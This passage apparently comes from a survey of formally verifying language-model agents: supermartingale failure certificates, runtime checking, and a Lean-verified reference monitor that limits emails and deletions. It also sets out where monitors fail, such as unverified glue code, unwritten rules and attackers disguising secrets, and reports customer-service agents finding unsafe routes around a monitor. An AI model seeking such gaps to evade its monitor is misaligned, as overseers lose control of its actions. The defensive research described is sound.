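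*PerMIT* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs of this kind to a language-model agent with persistent memory. It divides the agent into a part that can call any tool but has restricted access to memory, and a part that can read all of the memory but can't call tools. The theorems hold for every strategy of the part with tools, including adversarial ones, so they don't depend on how the language model responds to its notes.

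The corresponding certificate for bounding the probability of failure is a supermartingale. This is a function V that assigns every state a non-negative number, is at least 1 at every failure state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of V at the starting state.

In the to-do example with p = 0.4, suppose the agent fails if its list reaches 20 notes. Let V(n) = 1.5^(n−20), which equals 1 at 20 notes. The average value after one step is

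0.4·1.5·V(n) + 0.6·V(n)/1.5 = 0.6·V(n) + 0.4·V(n) = V(n).

Starting from one note, the probability of failure is therefore at most 1.5^−19, or about 0.00045. The true value is 0.00015. The algebra holds for every n, so no cut-off is needed.

Certificates can also work where cutting off the memory fails. For the agent that learns from every task, let V be 1/(n + 2) after n tasks without a failure, and 1 after a failure. V also stays constant on average, and it starts at ½, exactly the probability of ever failing. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) combines certificates for safety with certificates for events that must happen infinitely often, extending the method to a much larger class of properties.

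The result depends on the accuracy of the assumed probabilities. If the true value of p is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the function in the first example rises by about 4% per step on average, and the probability of reaching 20 notes is 0.0041, nine times the certified limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proposes checking the certificate during operation. A single increase in V doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, because V only has to avoid increasing on average. The method therefore collects evidence from the stream of states and raises an alarm once there is enough. This could be useful for agents, since their behaviour can change as their notes accumulate, but the alarm may come after the failure.

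Verifying the average for a language-model agent would require knowing the model's output probabilities for everything its context window could contain. Verification is feasible only if V depends on quantities that the software controls, such as the number of emails the agent may still send. There seem to be no published supermartingale certificates for language-model agents.

### Verifying the component that checks every action

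In the deployment and email examples, the proof relied on ordinary software that checks each action before it happens. Security engineers call this software a reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 report by James Anderson. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents whose instructions and data an attacker can influence. The attacker may know the security policy but can't bypass the monitor or change its rules. An engineer can then verify the monitor and treat the language model, its context and its notes as a source of arbitrary requests.

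Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a monitor of this kind in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also prove theorems about their code. In their main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a confidential report, and may do so only once. The monitor requires the text to come from a program that removes the confidential fields, and the address to come from a designated directory. It counts each attempt before the mail tool runs, so even a failed attempt uses up the permission. The agent can propose any calls in any order, and its messages can contain anything.

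Their proofs also cover changes to the rules. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. If someone extends the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, so the agent can then delete A again but not B. To rule out this kind of breakage, Lean compares the usage counters under the old and new rules. If every call that was possible before has a match under the new rules, and the counters stay matched, every old workflow still works, whatever its length. In a test set of 51 changes that Shivakumar and colleagues wrote themselves, the check certified all 21 harmless changes and none of the 30 that broke a workflow. It doesn't show that the new rules are safe. For example, raising the limit on emails breaks no workflow but allows a second email.

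Fred Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor limited to observing a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. In practice, the property must also depend on things the monitor can observe.

| Property | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|
| At most one email per task | yes, with a counter |
| No deployment without approval | yes, with one yes-or-no field |
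| No confidential text in emails | yes, if the labels on the data are correct |
| A program that the agent starts does no harm | only if the monitor also checks that program's actions |
| The summary is accurate | no, because this depends on its meaning |
| The agent completes its task | no, because the monitor can refuse actions but can't supply them |

A monitor can also limit the probability of a failure. Suppose a scanner misses a secret in an outgoing email with probability at most 0.01, whatever happened before, and the monitor allows three emails. The probability of a leak by email is then at most 0.03, however large the agent's notes are and however long it runs. With no limit on emails, an agent that kept trying would eventually leak a secret if its chance stayed at 0.01 per email. An attacker might also find a way to disguise secrets so that the scanner always misses them. *Efficient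 and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* has to assume that attackers can't invalidate its failure probabilities this way.

The proofs also depend on several assumptions they don't establish. In *Agenra*, the Python code connecting the verified core to the tools is unverified, the tools must do only what their descriptions state, and the software must process one call at a time. The boundary around the monitor doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code, which matters for a coding agent that can run its own programs in the same process.

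A monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote down. If the policy checked only whether the text was public, the agent in the example could send Alice unrelated public text instead of the report. Translating requirements into formal rules is hard to automate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of the formal planning descriptions that language models wrote had the right meaning.

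Strict monitoring can also make an agent nearly useless. In a study of customer-service agents that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe routes. In most settings, they therefore completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. A verified monitor whose rules covered those routes would have blocked them too, but it wouldn't have helped the agents find a safe one.
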